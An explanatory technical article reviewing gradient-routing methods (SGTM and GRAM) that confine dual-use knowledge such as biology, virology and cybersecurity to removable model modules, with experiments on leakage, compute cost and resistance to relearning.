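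Masking an activation also distorts what earlier layers learn. Suppose *x* is the product of an earlier weight *c* and an input of 1, with *c* = 1. The gradient of *c* is −1, and half of it comes through each neuron. A mask at *h*₁ cuts off neuron 1's half, so *c* moves only half as far as it should. SGTM leaves the gradient of *c* at −1, and whether *c* moves depends only on whether it belongs to the module. Shilov and colleagues consider this distortion one reason the 2024 method harmed training.

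On retain data, SGTM sets neuron 2 to zero before computing the output, which trains neuron 1 to produce the right output alone. Suppose the next example is labelled retain data, with *x* = 1 and a target of 1. If both neurons were active, the output would be 1.13, which is too high, so training would lower neuron 1's own output from 0.5 to about 0.48. Neuron 1 would then be further from the target once neuron 2 was removed. With neuron 2 set to zero, the output is 0.5, which is too low, so one step raises *w*₁ to 0.55 and *a* to 1.025. Neuron 1 alone then outputs about 0.56.

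### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues began with Spanish as the forget data because a program can identify it without error, which let them control the labels exactly. They had Claude 3 Haiku translate a collection of simple English children's stories into Spanish, and trained a 64-million-parameter model on both versions, about 1.2 billion tokens. In each of the 12 blocks, the module had 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP hidden units. Spanish has many tokens that the English stories lack, so the team let both languages update the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the input.

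In the perfect-label setting, the team labelled all the Spanish stories as forget data and a random quarter of the English stories as retain data, and left the rest of the English stories unlabelled. They then imitated a classifier with imperfect recall by moving some of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled data.

Deleting a module can leave a model that gives Spanish words very low probabilities. Its loss on Spanish would then be very high even if it still had some knowledge of the language. To correct this, the team trained one number for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, which raises or lowers the model's score for that token in every context. They fitted these numbers on both languages, giving English a hundred times the weight of Spanish so that the correction would not damage the English predictions. They did the same for the filtered models.

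Whenever any Spanish was unlabelled, SGTM had a higher loss on Spanish than data filtering or the 2024 form of gradient routing. Its English loss was higher than filtering's, but lower than the 2024 method's at every rate of missing labels. With 1% of the Spanish stories unlabelled, the SGTM model's Spanish loss was almost as high as that of a model trained on no Spanish, and its final English loss was about what the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

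Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM and filtering throughout training at equal English loss, because a model that is worse at English may also be worse at Spanish. SGTM still had the higher Spanish loss. They also varied the classifier's rates of false positives and false negatives. SGTM removed more knowledge of Spanish than filtering did at most settings, though not at perfect recall, and its advantage was greatest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish stories. Its disadvantage on English was greatest when the classifier was accurate, so a developer with a very good classifier would have the least reason to use SGTM.

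### Measuring leakage

A higher loss on Spanish does not say how much the core learned from the unlabelled stories. To express this as a quantity of text, Shilov and colleagues trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories and increasing amounts of Spanish. These models gave them a curve relating the number of Spanish tokens in the training data to the loss on Spanish. For any SGTM model they could then find the number of Spanish tokens that would have brought an ordinary model to the same loss. Leakage is that number divided by the number of unlabelled forget tokens:

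leakage = equivalent forget tokens in ordinary training / unlabelled forget tokens in the SGTM run

In one run, 20% of the Spanish data, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After deletion, the model's loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%, compared with 100% by definition for data filtering.

For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. At 40%, about 287 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled, so 2% leakage would be equivalent to training normally on fewer than 6 million Spanish tokens.

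The team repeated the measurement on models of about 8, 18 and 34 million parameters, and the larger models leaked less at every rate of missing labels. The module had one head and 64 hidden units in every model, so it made up a smaller share of the larger ones. By contrast, research on data poisoning that Shilov and colleagues cite found that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, which suggests that filters would have to become more accurate with scale. If leakage kept falling, SGTM would not have that problem. But the trend covers only a narrow range of very small models, and the larger ones also trained on more text, which gave their modules more labelled Spanish to specialise on.

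The measure may also understate SGTM's leakage. The team did not apply the correction for implausibly low probabilities when calculating leakage, to simplify comparisons between sizes. If deletion raised the Spanish loss partly by making Spanish words artificially unlikely, the equivalent number of tokens would be too low. The correction was meant to prevent this, and the published leakage figures do not show how much it would have changed them.

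### Gradient evidence for absorption

The low leakage is consistent with the module absorbing the unlabelled Spanish. To look for absorption more directly, Shilov and colleagues used a bilingual model trained on perfectly labelled data. They gave it test stories in both languages without masks, as if every story were unlabelled, and computed the gradients for the module and the core.

The core has far more weights than the module, so they divided the size of each part's gradient by the size of its weights. This relative gradient norm estimates how much a story would change each part relative to its existing weights. Spanish stories changed the module proportionally more than the core, and English stories did the reverse. The module also received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English. These results fit the absorption hypothesis.

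The result for the core is weaker, since its updates from Spanish were only slightly smaller than those from English. Yet the leakage measurements suggest that the core learned very little from the unlabelled Spanish stories. Shilov and colleagues suspect that what the core learns depends more on the direction of the updates than on their size. Many small updates in different directions would largely cancel out, for example, but the team did not measure directions.

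Proportional figures can also understate how much the core changes. The core has about 31 times as many heads and hidden units as the module. If individual weights in both parts are similar in size, the core's overall norm is about √31, or 5.6, times as large. A Spanish story could then cause a proportional change five times as large in the module as in the core and still change the core slightly more in total.

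The test also examined only a finished model. Absorption has to begin during training, and the core would learn as usual from documents that arrive before the module has specialised. Shilov and colleagues treat their results as confirmation of the mechanism. Roland and colleagues later saw a similar advantage over filtering in larger models with missing labels. They attribute it to absorption, but list as an open question whether direct investigation would support that explanation.

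### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In the second experiment, the classifier's errors were real. Shilov and colleagues trained models of 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classification service. They gave each article only its highest-scoring topic. Biology, the forget data, accounted for 3.7% of the tokens, or about 137 million. They labelled a random 10% of the remaining data as retain data and left the rest unlabelled.

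An article that the service classed as medicine or chemistry could still contain a lot of biology. The team therefore compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, while the strict filter also removed those labelled as medicine and health, chemistry, or earth and environment. The filtered models trained for the same number of steps as the others, using more text from the remaining topics. In each block, the module again had one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP hidden units.

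At equal loss on general subjects such as culture, geography and history, the SGTM model had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model. The same was true at equal loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment. SGTM seems to have kept some of the knowledge in articles on those subjects while learning less of their biology than the weakly filtered model did.

The team repeated the experiment with military history and warfare as the forget subject, and history, biography and transport as the related subjects. As before, SGTM gave a better trade-off than both filters and ended with a higher loss on the text it was meant to retain.

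#### The cost in training compute

A difference in loss is hard to interpret because each further reduction takes more computation than the last. Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models of four sizes, from 34 to 254 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each kind of text:

ℓ = *αC*^(−*β*)

Here ℓ is the loss, *C* is the computation used in training, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted separately for biology, related subjects and general subjects. The curves convert each model's final loss into the amount of ordinary training that would produce it. A compute penalty of 38% means ordinary training could reach the same loss with 38% less computation than the full baseline run.

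| Test text | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General subjects | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The penalty should be high for biology and low for everything else. The negative figures mean that the filtered models did better on general subjects than the unfiltered baseline, because they had spent more of their training on those subjects. Shilov and colleagues give SGTM's penalty on general subjects as 5% in most places and 6% in one.

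A difference of one percentage point is probably smaller than the error in these estimates. The weak filter removed 3.7% of the tokens, so replacing them increased the amount of other text by only about 4%, yet the estimated gain was 10%. SGTM's disadvantage is also larger than 5% when it is compared with filtering. Its performance on general subjects was equivalent to using about 95% of the baseline's computation, and the weakly filtered model's was equivalent to using about 110%, which puts SGTM roughly 14% behind.

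SGTM's advantage over the weak filter on biology can look small or large. Its penalty was 99%, only four points above the weak filter's 95%. But those penalties mean that the SGTM model matched the biology performance of a baseline trained with 1% of the computation, while the weakly filtered model matched one trained with 5%, a fivefold difference. Shilov and colleagues concede that filtering looks adequate on these figures, but expect missed documents to matter more in larger models.

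#### Testing the mask itself

SGTM differs from the 2024 method in several ways, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of masking weights. The team also trained four other variants on Wikipedia, all with the same module size as SGTM. The variant that masked activation gradients, as Cloud and colleagues had done, achieved about as good a trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge as the weak filter, but it learned far more slowly. It finished training with roughly the same losses as the weakly filtered model had after 20% of its training.

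Another variant set the core's activations to zero on forget data, so the module had to predict biology by itself. Its trade-off was also close to the weak filter's, and it lost less efficiency.

The remaining two variants kept SGTM's approach but let forget data update some weights outside the module. One let it update the output weights of the attention heads and the MLPs, the counterparts of *a* in the two-neuron example. The other also let it update the remaining attention weights. Both variants ended with a lower loss than SGTM on the text to be retained, but they had a worse trade-off between removing biology knowledge and keeping other knowledge than SGTM or either filter. These results are the most direct evidence for blocking updates to the output weights as well, because the rest of the training rule stayed the same.

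#### Effects outside the module

SGTM also changes how the model represents a subject. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) used the same Wikipedia set-up to test whether knowledge is easier to remove when a model represents it separately. They trained six models, applying SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps, and compared the final-layer activations on different kinds of articles.

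The gap between biology and the other subjects grew as more steps used SGTM, mostly between 40% and 60% of steps. A gap three to four times smaller also opened between retain articles and articles on subjects close to biology, even though SGTM had treated both groups identically. Wybitul and colleagues suspect absorption, because the related articles contain unlabelled biology and the module would therefore affect them more than articles about, say, geography.

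They applied post-hoc unlearning methods to the complete models, without ever deleting the module. For the same rise in the loss on biology, RMU caused about a quarter as much damage to other knowledge in the most separated models as in the ordinary one. A method that directly raises the loss on forget data gave a similar result. With a method that pushes the weights away from their original values, the damage was lower by a factor of only about 1.3, which is within measurement error. The module was still active when they compared the activations, so some of the separation may have come from its output, and the experiment does not show how the core alone represents biology.

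### How much training brings biology back

Shilov and colleagues gave the SGTM model the same relearning test as the RMU and filtered models. They fine-tuned all its weights on equal parts biology and other text, with about 260,000 biology tokens per step, until it reached the unfiltered baseline's loss on biology.

| Model | Steps to reach the baseline's loss on biology |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Weak filter | 325 |
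| Strict filter | 350 |
| SGTM | 350 |

The SGTM model lasted through 350 steps of training on biology, seven times as many as the RMU model. Those steps used about 92 million tokens, two thirds of the amount of biology in the original training data. For the first 150 steps, the SGTM model also had a higher loss on biology than the strictly filtered model.

General damage could account for some of this. The SGTM model had a slightly higher loss on general subjects than either filtered model, and a weaker model might take longer to learn any subject. Shilov and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning earlier versions of the filtered models on biology in the same way. They used the weakly filtered model from step 8,500 and the strictly filtered model from step 8,000, out of 9,689 training steps. At these points, both had a slightly higher loss on general subjects than the finished SGTM model.

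Under these conditions, the SGTM model needed about as many steps as the weakly filtered one. It stayed ahead of the strictly filtered model for only about the first 100 steps. The original tie with the strict filter therefore somewhat overstates SGTM's resistance. The SGTM model is still far more resistant than the RMU model, and general damage cannot explain a gap that large.

Early in retraining, the SGTM model's loss on biology fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, and the two then followed the same course. Shilov and colleagues infer that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially, so a little training restored it, but that a substantial part was hard to recover. An attacker who needed only the easily recovered part would need less training than the 350-step figure implies.

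### The model before deletion

Switching the module on for approved users is worthwhile only if the complete model is good at the subject. In the main Wikipedia experiment, the complete model was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85% before deletion, so a biologist would have gained little from access to it.

The likely reason is that labelled biology could train only one attention head and 64 hidden units in each block. The core could use what it had learned from other data to help predict biology, but the labelled biology articles could not update it. To let biology train more weights, the team enlarged the module to 256 hidden units and let biology update the embeddings and the MLP output weights outside it. They also labelled a larger share of the general articles as retain data.

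The penalty on biology before deletion then fell to 30%. The penalty on related subjects was 3%, and the model was about 1% better than the baseline on general subjects. After deletion, the penalty on biology rose to 88%, compared with 99% for the stricter version and 95% for data filtering. The relaxed version was therefore much more useful for biology before deletion, but deleting the module removed less of that knowledge. Shilov and colleagues call these findings early and did not report how quickly fine-tuning would restore biology in this version.

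### What loss cannot show about dangerous ability

All of these results measure how well a model predicts text. Shilov and colleagues did not use WMDP, because models of this size would do too poorly on it for the scores to be informative. They did check whether a few badly predicted words caused the higher average loss on biology, and found that the loss had risen moderately across many tokens, which suggests that the model lost knowledge broadly.

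Even a broad rise in loss does not show which knowledge a model has lost. A wrong guess about the name of a beetle counts as much as a wrong guess about a step in a laboratory procedure, and most biology articles on Wikipedia have nothing to do with weapons. A model could lose much of its general biology but keep the few facts that matter to an attacker, or lose those facts with hardly any change in its average loss. Chen and colleagues tested their filtered models directly on harmful capabilities, but the losses in the SGTM experiments cannot be converted into a score of that kind. Anthropic acknowledges the same limitation for the method that followed SGTM, which it has also evaluated on next-token prediction rather than real tasks.

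The compute penalty is also hard to extrapolate to larger models. In the Wikipedia experiment, a model trained with 1% of the baseline's computation learns almost no biology. If a baseline took ten thousand times as much computation to train, 1% of that would still be a hundred times the whole Wikipedia run, and a model could learn a lot of biology with it. So a model rated at the same percentage could be harmless at one scale and dangerous at another.

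The choice of subjects probably also made the task easier. Spanish differs from English in almost every word, and biology probably made up a larger share of Wikipedia than hazardous text would of a real corpus. A rarer subject would give the module fewer labelled examples to specialise on, and absorption depends on that specialisation.

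## Gradient-routed auxiliary modules: one removable module per subject

Each model in the SGTM experiments had one module, so a developer could offer the model only with all of the hazardous knowledge or none of it. A laboratory that studies viruses and a company that tests its own network need different parts of that knowledge. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues published a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which gives each subject its own module in a single model. Eight of the eleven researchers work at AE Studio. Two others, Alex Cloud and Cem Anil of Anthropic, had also worked on SGTM.

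### One core and several modules

GRAM changes only the MLP in each transformer block. The MLP gets one large core and several smaller modules, one per subject. All of them read the same residual stream *x*, and the block adds up the outputs of those that are switched on:

MLP(*x*) = core(*x*) + Σₖ *m*ₖ · moduleₖ(*x*)

The indicator *m*ₖ is 1 when module *k* is on and 0 when it is off. The core has no indicator because it is always on. The modules are extra hidden units sorted into groups. SGTM also reserved attention heads for its module, but in GRAM all subjects share the same attention heads.

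The model that Roland and colleagues later trained on real dual-use text has 800 million parameters in 24 blocks. In each block, the core has 6,400 hidden units and each of the four modules has 640. Each module contains about 49 million weights across all the blocks.

Unlike a mixture of experts, GRAM has no learned router. The label on a batch of training text determines which module is on, and after training the developer sets the indicators for each deployment. An earlier abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, called the method GR-MoE (gradient-routed mixture-of-experts), a name that could mislead readers on this point. In that abstract, Roland and colleagues described models of 48 million to 2 billion parameters and claimed that the method preserved abilities better than LoRA. The final paper withdraws much of that claim, since the two performed about equally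 in its main test on real text. The abstract also reported 30% compute efficiency on removed subjects, while the final paper's average for the 800-million-parameter model is 54%.

The exact form of the modules seems to matter little. In models of 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues replaced the added hidden units with LoRA adapters of the same size but kept GRAM's training rule, and the results hardly changed. Conversely, adding small MLPs to a finished base model by fine-tuning gave about the same results as using ordinary adapters. GRAM's distinguishing feature is therefore when and how its modules learn.

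### What 200 batches of text would train

Training processes text in batches and updates the weights after each one. The developer chooses three numbers that govern these updates:

- The auxiliary factor sets how often training draws text on a subject, relative to that subject's share of the corpus.
- The auxiliary spread is the probability that a batch on a subject updates the core as well as the subject's module.
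- The core robustness is the probability that a randomly chosen module is on while the model trains on general text.

The 800-million-parameter model used a spread of 0.5 and a robustness of 0.2. Suppose it trains on 100 batches of virology papers. The core and the virology module are on for all of them, and the other three modules are off. The virology module learns from all 100 batches, while the core learns from about 50 and stays frozen for the rest.

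Now suppose the model trains on 100 batches of general text. The core's weights are updated on every batch. The core makes predictions alone on about 80 of them, and a randomly chosen module is also switched on for the other 20 or so. With four modules, the virology module is on for about five batches. It contributes to the predictions on those batches, but its weights do not change.

Virology makes up only 0.25% of the tokens in the real corpus, so if training drew text in proportion, those 100 virology batches would be scattered among about 40,000 general ones.

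Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simpler account, which describes a spread of zero: only the virology module learns from virology text, while the general-purpose weights are frozen. At a spread of 0.5, half of the virology batches also train the general-purpose weights, which remain after deletion. It is puzzling that deleting the module would still remove the subject, and even more puzzling that a developer would choose such a setting. Roland and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of the spread on a collection of children's stories, using a scale based on training time.

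### The compute ratio

The compute ratio expresses a model's loss as a point in the training of a baseline, which is an ordinary transformer trained on all the data. Roland and colleagues recorded the baseline's loss on each subject about 100 times during its training and fitted a curve to the results:

*L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*₀)^(−*α*)

Here *s* is the number of training steps, and *A*, *s*₀ and *α* are constants fitted separately for each subject. Turning the formula around gives the step at which the baseline reached any particular loss ℓ:

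*s*(ℓ) = (*A*/ℓ)^(1/*α*) − *s*₀

The compute ratio divides this step for the tested model by the same quantity for the finished baseline:

compute ratio = *s*(final loss of the tested model) / *s*(final loss of the baseline)

Suppose *s*₀ is 0, *α* is 0.1, and the baseline finishes at step 10,000 with a loss of 3.98. After the developer deletes a module, the tested model has a loss of 4.27. The baseline reached that loss at step 5,000, so the compute ratio is 0.5. A model that matched the finished baseline would have a ratio of 1. The curve continues beyond the end of the baseline's training, so a model with a loss below 3.98 would score above 1.

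The raw difference in loss, 0.29, is hard to interpret by itself. If *α* were 0.05 for another subject, the baseline would have passed 4.27 at step 2,500, and the same two losses would give a ratio of 0.25. The baseline would then have needed the last three quarters of its training to improve by 0.29, compared with the last half on the first subject. Converting losses into training time lets Roland and colleagues compare subjects of different difficulty and models of different sizes. The compute penalty in the SGTM experiments is roughly one minus this ratio, although Shilov and colleagues took their curves from finished models of several sizes.

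Much of what a model needs to predict a virology paper is ordinary English and the conventions of scientific writing, which it can learn from other texts. Even a model that has never trained on a subject therefore scores well above zero, so a ratio of 0.5 does not mean that half of the knowledge is gone. The right baseline for a model whose module has been deleted is the score of a model that never trained on the subject.

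### Switching story topics on and off

The story test used SimpleStories, a set of about two million short children's stories that a language model wrote, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave one module to each of the first four topics in alphabetical order: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. Stories on the other 44 topics served as general text. The model had 26 million parameters in eight blocks, with a spread of 0.3 and a robustness of 0.5.

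This arrangement gave five capability profiles, one with no modules and four with a single module each. GRAM covered all five with one training run. For comparison, the team trained five filtered models from scratch, one on the general stories alone and four on the general stories plus one topic. GRAM's core had 1,856 hidden units per block and each module had 192, so the core plus one module was as wide as a filtered model's MLP.

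The team also tested whether fine-tuning would bring a removed topic back. They trained each model for 75 more steps on 128 short passages from each forgotten topic. The table gives compute ratios averaged over the five profiles and three repetitions of the training.

| Method | General topics | Retained topics | Forgotten topics | Forgotten topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
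| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Separately fine-tuned copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM and filtering differ by at most 0.02 in any column, which is within measurement uncertainty. Fine-tuning raised both by 0.09, so the GRAM model learned about as much from the passages as models trained without the topic did.

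MaxEnt started from the finished baseline and was trained for 2,000 more steps to suppress the unwanted topics, with a separate model for each profile. This lowered performance on the forgotten topics only to 0.84, and the brief fine-tuning brought it back to 0.98, almost level with the baseline. MaxEnt did about as well as GRAM on the retained and general topics, so it would have looked much more competitive in a test without fine-tuning.

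The adapters and the fine-tuned copies score lower on the forgotten topics than models trained on filtered data, but they are also worse on general stories. Both started from a base model trained on only part of the general stories, because the later fine-tuning had to fit within the same training budget. Their weaker overall performance probably accounts for some of the apparent forgetting.

#### Why DEMix did so badly

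DEMix's score of 0.26 on the forgotten topics is unimpressive because it also scores 0.25 on general topics and 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to keep. Its experts are all the same size, and the active one has no core MLP beside it, so an expert for alien stories has to learn ordinary storytelling from alien stories alone. In GRAM, the core MLP can learn ordinary storytelling, and the alien module can specialise in what is particular to aliens.

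Roland and colleagues attribute DEMix's poor results to the missing core and the uneven amounts of data. That explanation fits the four topic experts better than the general expert, which trained on 44 of the 48 topics and still reached only 0.25. Another problem with their DEMix setup or training may also have contributed, so the comparison is weak evidence against domain experts in general.

#### Differences between topics

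The averages hide large differences between the four topics, which appear in the compute ratios that Roland and colleagues give for each profile. In the next table, the figures for deleted and filtered topics come from the profile that keeps only general stories.

| Topic | GRAM, module on | GRAM, module deleted | Filtered model, topic kept | Filtered model, topic removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
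| Alien encounters | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Bygone eras | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Deleting the deadline module set the model back to where the baseline had been after 61% of its training. Deleting the module for bygone eras changed the score by about 0.02, which is within measurement error. The filtered model could predict stories about bygone eras nearly as well without training on them, presumably because they resemble other stories in most respects. GRAM, like filtering, failed to separate the topic. A developer would need to know how well filtering works on a hazardous subject before expecting a module for it to be useful.

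Sample stories show what deletion did in the easier cases. In one opening, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. GRAM continued the story with a small, glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with silver robots working in the fields when the module was deleted. The model trained without alien stories also wrote about a robot. In another opening, a boy has ten minutes left to light fireworks. GRAM mentioned a clock ticking down when the deadline module was on, and dropped the time pressure when it was off.

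These are single examples, but they are more coherent than the broken sentences Cloud and colleagues got in 2024 after deleting knowledge of trees. However, a deadline is a plot feature and an alien is a stock character, and neither resembles a body of technical facts. The story test is therefore mainly evidence that the training rule can separate kinds of text.

### How much the core should learn from a subject

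Roland and colleagues tested the effect of the spread by training story models with different values of it, keeping the robustness at 0.5. The middle row of this table shows the GRAM model from the main comparison.

| Spread | General topics | Retained topics | Forgotten topics | Forgotten topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
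| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Freezing the core on every alien story keeps it from learning about storytelling from those stories. It also hurts the alien module, which relies on the core's features. Raising the spread from 0 to 1 improved the retained topics by 0.16 but the general topics by only 0.07. The benefit of letting the core learn from virology would therefore go mostly to virologists, whose version of the model keeps the virology module.

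With a spread of 1, the core learned from every story on the four topics. It kept much of that knowledge after deletion, and fine-tuning restored nearly all the rest. The result, 0.97, is about as bad as MaxEnt's. Switching a module on during training is therefore not enough to keep a topic out of the core, and the developer also has to freeze the core some of the time.

At a spread of 0.3, the core trained on almost a third of the topic batches, yet it was no better at the forgotten topics than a filtered model. Absorption could explain part of this, because the module is on for all of those batches.

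General weakness could explain another part. With a spread of 0, the core scored 0.69 on the forgotten topics, well below the filtered models' 0.78. A core that never learned from alien stories is unlikely to know less about aliens than a model that never saw them, so the gap more likely comes from its poorer grasp of stories in general, on which it scored 0.90 against 0.96. A little leakage of the topic into the core would raise its score, while being slightly worse at everything would lower it. Both effects may contribute to GRAM's close match with filtering at a spread of 0.3, and averages like these cannot separate them.

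#### Switching on random modules

The robustness setting deals with a different problem, which is that switching on a module can make the model worse at general text. If modules were never on during general training, neuron 1 in the two-neuron network would learn to produce the right output by itself, and switching on neuron 2 would then push the total past the target. The same thing happened in the story model when the robustness was 0. The core scored 0.98 on general stories with every module deleted, but 0.87 with one module on. In a real deployment, a laboratory with access to virology would get a model that was worse at everything else.

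Between 0.4 and 0.8, both versions scored about 0.93. At 1, the core always had a module beside it in training and came to depend on the module's output, so its score with every module deleted fell to 0.79. Higher settings also reduced performance on the retained topics, from 1.05 to 0.92 over the whole range, which Roland and colleagues attribute to less specialised modules. Performance on the forgotten topics fell slightly too, from 0.77 to 0.71.

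They recommend a spread of 0.3 to 0.5 and a robustness of 0.2 to 0.5. The 800-million-parameter model used a spread of 0.5 and a robustness of 0.2, at the edges of these ranges, which favours retaining knowledge over strict removal. The ranges come mainly from the story model, where the four topics made up a much larger share of the text than virology does in a real corpus.

#### How often to draw a subject's text

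The right auxiliary factor depended on how the software accumulates gradients. Large models usually process several small batches and add up their gradients before updating the weights. If one small batch contains virology and the next contains general text, the general text may add to the virology module's gradient, and training cannot remove that contribution from the sum afterwards. Because the corpus contains so little virology, general text could easily outweigh it in the module's gradient. Roland and colleagues consider the opposite error, virology adding to the core's gradient, largely harmless because the core is large and already learns from many virology batches by design.

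In most runs on real text, the team avoided mixing by making all the small batches in an update follow the same rule. Each update then used only virology text or only general text, and the models learned the dual-use subjects poorly. To compensate, the team drew the dual-use text three or four times as often during training.

A later method allows the batches to be mixed safely. For each small batch, the program uses detached copies of the weights in any module that must not learn from it. These copies give the same output but pass no gradient back to the originals. In a test with 200 million parameters and a factor of 1, this raised GRAM's compute ratio on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the ratio on forgotten subjects, which went from 0.70 to 0.69. The ordinary baseline had also dropped to 0.76 when its updates were not mixed, so the modules did not cause much of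 the original problem. The test used only one run for each setting.

A factor can also be too high. Roland and colleagues switched to mixed updates for their 5-billion-parameter model but forgot to lower the factor, and the model learned more virology than they had intended. They now believe a factor of 1 would be enough.

### From four topics to twenty

A developer may want to control more than four subjects. Roland and colleagues trained more story models with 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 modules, keeping the chosen topics at 20% of the training tokens in total. Training switches on at most one module at a time, so the extra modules took up memory but did not add computation per step.

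The compute ratio on general stories stayed at about 0.88 throughout, and the retained topics stayed between 0.89 and 0.91. The forgotten topics scored between 0.65 and 0.74 before fine-tuning and between 0.71 and 0.84 afterwards, and both sets of scores rose somewhat as the number of modules grew. Roland and colleagues expected this, because each module had less text to specialise on. Each topic supplied 5% of the tokens when there were four topics, but with twenty topics each supplied only 1%, which is still four times virology's share in the experiments on real text.

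## Tests of auxiliary modules on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics

To find out whether modules can also hold technical knowledge, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on a mixture closer to a real training corpus. General text supplied about 16 billion tokens: 13.4 billion from the educational web pages of FineWeb-Edu, 2.4 billion from program code and 160 million from scientific papers. Four subjects supplied about 40 million tokens each, which together made up 1% of the total:

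- virology, from papers in Europe PMC, a repository of biomedical research;
- cybersecurity, from papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems;
- nuclear physics, from papers in the US Department of Energy's research repository and on a preprint server;
- specialist code, from programs in Lisp, a language rare enough to stand in for a company's private code.

The team took all Lisp out of the general code. They also converted the general papers to text the same way as the papers on the four subjects. Without general papers in the training data, a model might predict virology papers badly just because it had never learned how scientific papers use headings and citations.

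The four sets cover whole fields. A paper on network traffic counts as cybersecurity, and most virology papers would not help anyone plan an attack. The experiment therefore tests whether a developer can remove a whole field, but not whether they can remove only its dangerous part.

### GRAM and its rivals

The team compared GRAM with data filtering, MaxEnt and two methods that fine-tune a filtered base model. For each subject, one method fine-tuned a complete copy of the model and the other trained a LoRA adapter with as many weights as a GRAM module. Both mixed general text into the fine-tuning data so that the model would keep its other abilities.

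All methods except filtering had the same training budget as the baseline. Modules and adapters add some computation to each training step, so the team shortened the GRAM and LoRA runs slightly.

To test whether the removed knowledge would return, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from each removed subject. The passages for each subject contained about 0.5 million tokens, or 1.3% of its training text. The researchers made up to 200 training passes over them and recorded the model's lowest loss on other text from the subject.

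The table's scores are compute ratios averaged over five capability profiles (no subjects, or one of the four). The baseline scores 1. The last two columns compare what all five profiles require with what the baseline requires. The scores come from the project page by Roland and colleagues, and the GRAM and LoRA parameter figures follow from the sizes of the modules and adapters.

| Method | General text | Retained subjects | Forgotten subjects | Forgotten subjects after fine-tuning | Training compute | Parameters served |
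|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 5× | 5× |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 1× | about 1.25× |
| LoRA adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 1× | about 1.25× |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 1× | 5× |

Roland and colleagues report that fine-tuning complete copies of the model gave results similar to GRAM and LoRA, but a developer would have to serve five full models. With one module on, GRAM uses only about 6% more weights per token than the baseline.

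Fine-tuning on half a million tokens brought MaxEnt's score back up from 0.46 to 0.91, so most of the knowledge had still been in the model. Before fine-tuning, MaxEnt had appeared to remove the subjects more thoroughly than filtering did. Its score was below that of models that had never trained on them, though it varied a lot between runs.

GRAM's removal was far more durable than MaxEnt's, but slightly less durable than filtering's. Fine-tuning raised GRAM's score on forgotten subjects by 0.09 and filtering's by 0.05. Their final scores differed by 0.05, which is more than the uncertainty in the two scores. Anthropic describes the two methods as about equally resistant, which is fair in comparison with MaxEnt but overlooks this gap. One possible reason for the difference is that GRAM's core, which learned from about half of the dual-use batches, kept traces of the subjects that a little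 training could strengthen.

On retained subjects, GRAM scored 0.97 and filtering scored 0.82. Roland and colleagues suggest that GRAM benefits from training on all four subjects, because what it learns about one helps with another. The training procedure could also explain much of the gap. At this size, neither method mixed subjects within an update, though the baseline did. The team raised GRAM's auxiliary factor to compensate but reports no such adjustment for the filtered models. The comparison therefore does not show that modules are better than filtering at retaining a subject.

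### Large differences between subjects

The average of 0.54 for forgotten subjects combines very different scores. The next table shows results for GRAM and LoRA with only the virology module or adapter on, and with all four on. In the columns for virology alone, the last three rows are forgotten subjects.

| Text | GRAM, virology on | LoRA, virology on | GRAM, all on | LoRA, all on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
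| General text | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Virology | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Lisp code | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

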